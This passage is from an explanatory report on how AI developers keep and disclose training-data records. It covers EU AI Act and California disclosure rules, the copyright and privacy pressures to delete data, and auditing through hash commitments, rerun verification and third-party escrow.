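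The index measures what companies disclose, not what records they keep, so a company that scores zero could still have a complete internal archive. The leading developers probably keep much of their cleaned training text, since they reuse it for later models. It's harder to guess whether they record the exact order of the documents or keep every failed attempt from reinforcement learning.

### What the law requires

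Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The trade publication PYMNTS reports that developers must list datasets and name the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of data taken from each, or the top 5 per cent for smaller companies. If a small cycling club's website hosted the only manual for a discontinued gear hub, the summary might not mention the website, let alone the manual.

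Article 53(1)(a) of the Act requires technical documentation, which regulators can request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data. This is more useful to an auditor, but it still describes the corpus rather than listing its contents.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. The duty to publish a training summary had applied since August 2025, so it remained in force.

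California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range, and they don't have to list the documents.

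These laws mainly serve copyright holders, consumers and regulators who want a general picture of the data, so their level of detail makes some sense. A regulator checking a forget set would need far more detail, and could examine only what the developer had chosen to keep.

### Reasons to delete

Copyright gives developers a reason to keep less data and fewer records. Wan and colleagues mention the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors. The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded. If a developer had trained a model on files like these, destroying every copy would make it impossible to retrain the model exactly or to score those books for influence. While a lawsuit is pending, the parties must preserve relevant evidence, but detailed records also make it easier for the next plaintiff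 to sue.

Privacy law also gives developers reason to delete training data. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure and bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. A developer that removes a person's records from its archive no longer has the complete corpus that its older models were trained on. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of several companies, including Google, Meta and Amazon, don't explain whether or how the companies remove a user's data from the training corpus on request.

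Storage cost is a weak excuse for deleting training text, though it is a better excuse for deleting checkpoints. Dolma3's deduplicated web text takes up 36.5 terabytes. Storing it would cost $730 a month at a hypothetical price of $20 per terabyte per month, while Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model cost about $2.75 million. A full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, at 12 bytes per weight, would take up 12 terabytes, and storing a thousand of them at the same price would cost $240,000 a month.

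Some developers may keep links instead of the content itself, particularly for pictures and videos. This saves space and avoids some legal trouble, but pages disappear, and whoever controls an address can change what is there. An investigator therefore can't reliably tell from the links what the model was trained on.

A good forget set is also dangerous. An attacker could use a complete list of documents that teach a weapons-related skill to learn that skill, and could also fine-tune another model on them. Kowal and colleagues' top-ranked examples sometimes did more harm than the full dataset. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this risk: OLMoTrace could make private or toxic material in the training data easier to find. A developer therefore has good reason not to publish the list, but outsiders then need another way to check it.

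### Checking records without publishing them

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. A developer could hash every document, then hash the hashes together in pairs, and repeat until a single hash remains. Publishing that last hash would commit the developer to the whole corpus without revealing any of it.

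The developer could later prove that a particular document was in the corpus by revealing the document and the hashes that connect it to the published hash. For a corpus of 1.26 billion documents, this takes about 31 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. Storing the hashes of all the documents would take about 40 gigabytes.

An auditor could use such a commitment to:

- confirm that the developer hasn't altered the record since publishing the hash,
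- check that the corpus for a retrained model is the old one minus the forget set,
- choose random positions in the discard pile and require the developer to produce those exact documents.

The last of these would make the sampling tests in the previous section much more credible, because a developer couldn't secretly leave embarrassing documents out of the set the auditor samples.

Hashes can't show what a document means or whether it taught the model anything. They also can't identify near-copies, since one extra space changes the hash. A plain list of hashes wouldn't keep a forget set secret either, because an attacker could hash millions of public web pages and look for matches. To prevent this, the developer would have to mix a secret key into each hash or let a trusted party answer queries about the list.

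A developer could also leave documents out of the record from the start. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer also record its code, random seeds and checkpoints, so that a verifier can rerun short stretches of training and see whether they lead to the next checkpoint. The verifier can also test the model on a document to help tell whether it was really in that stretch, because a model does unusually well for a while on text it has just trained on. These checks could expose a largely false record, but if the verifier reran 1 per cent of the training, any one hidden document would have a 99 per cent chance of falling outside the part it checked.

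Escrow would allow a more thorough audit. A trusted third party, such as a government institute, would hold the full text and let approved auditors search it, read samples and compute influence scores. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that auditors could get useful scores from a stand-in model if the developer also disclosed the original model's architecture, though training that stand-in at full scale would be very expensive. The third party would need legal permission to hold copyrighted and personal material, and very good security because attackers would want to steal the hazardous documents.

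Either arrangement works best if it begins before training. A hash published after a dispute starts proves only that the developer hasn't changed its records since the hash was published, and a third party can't hold text that the developer has deleted.
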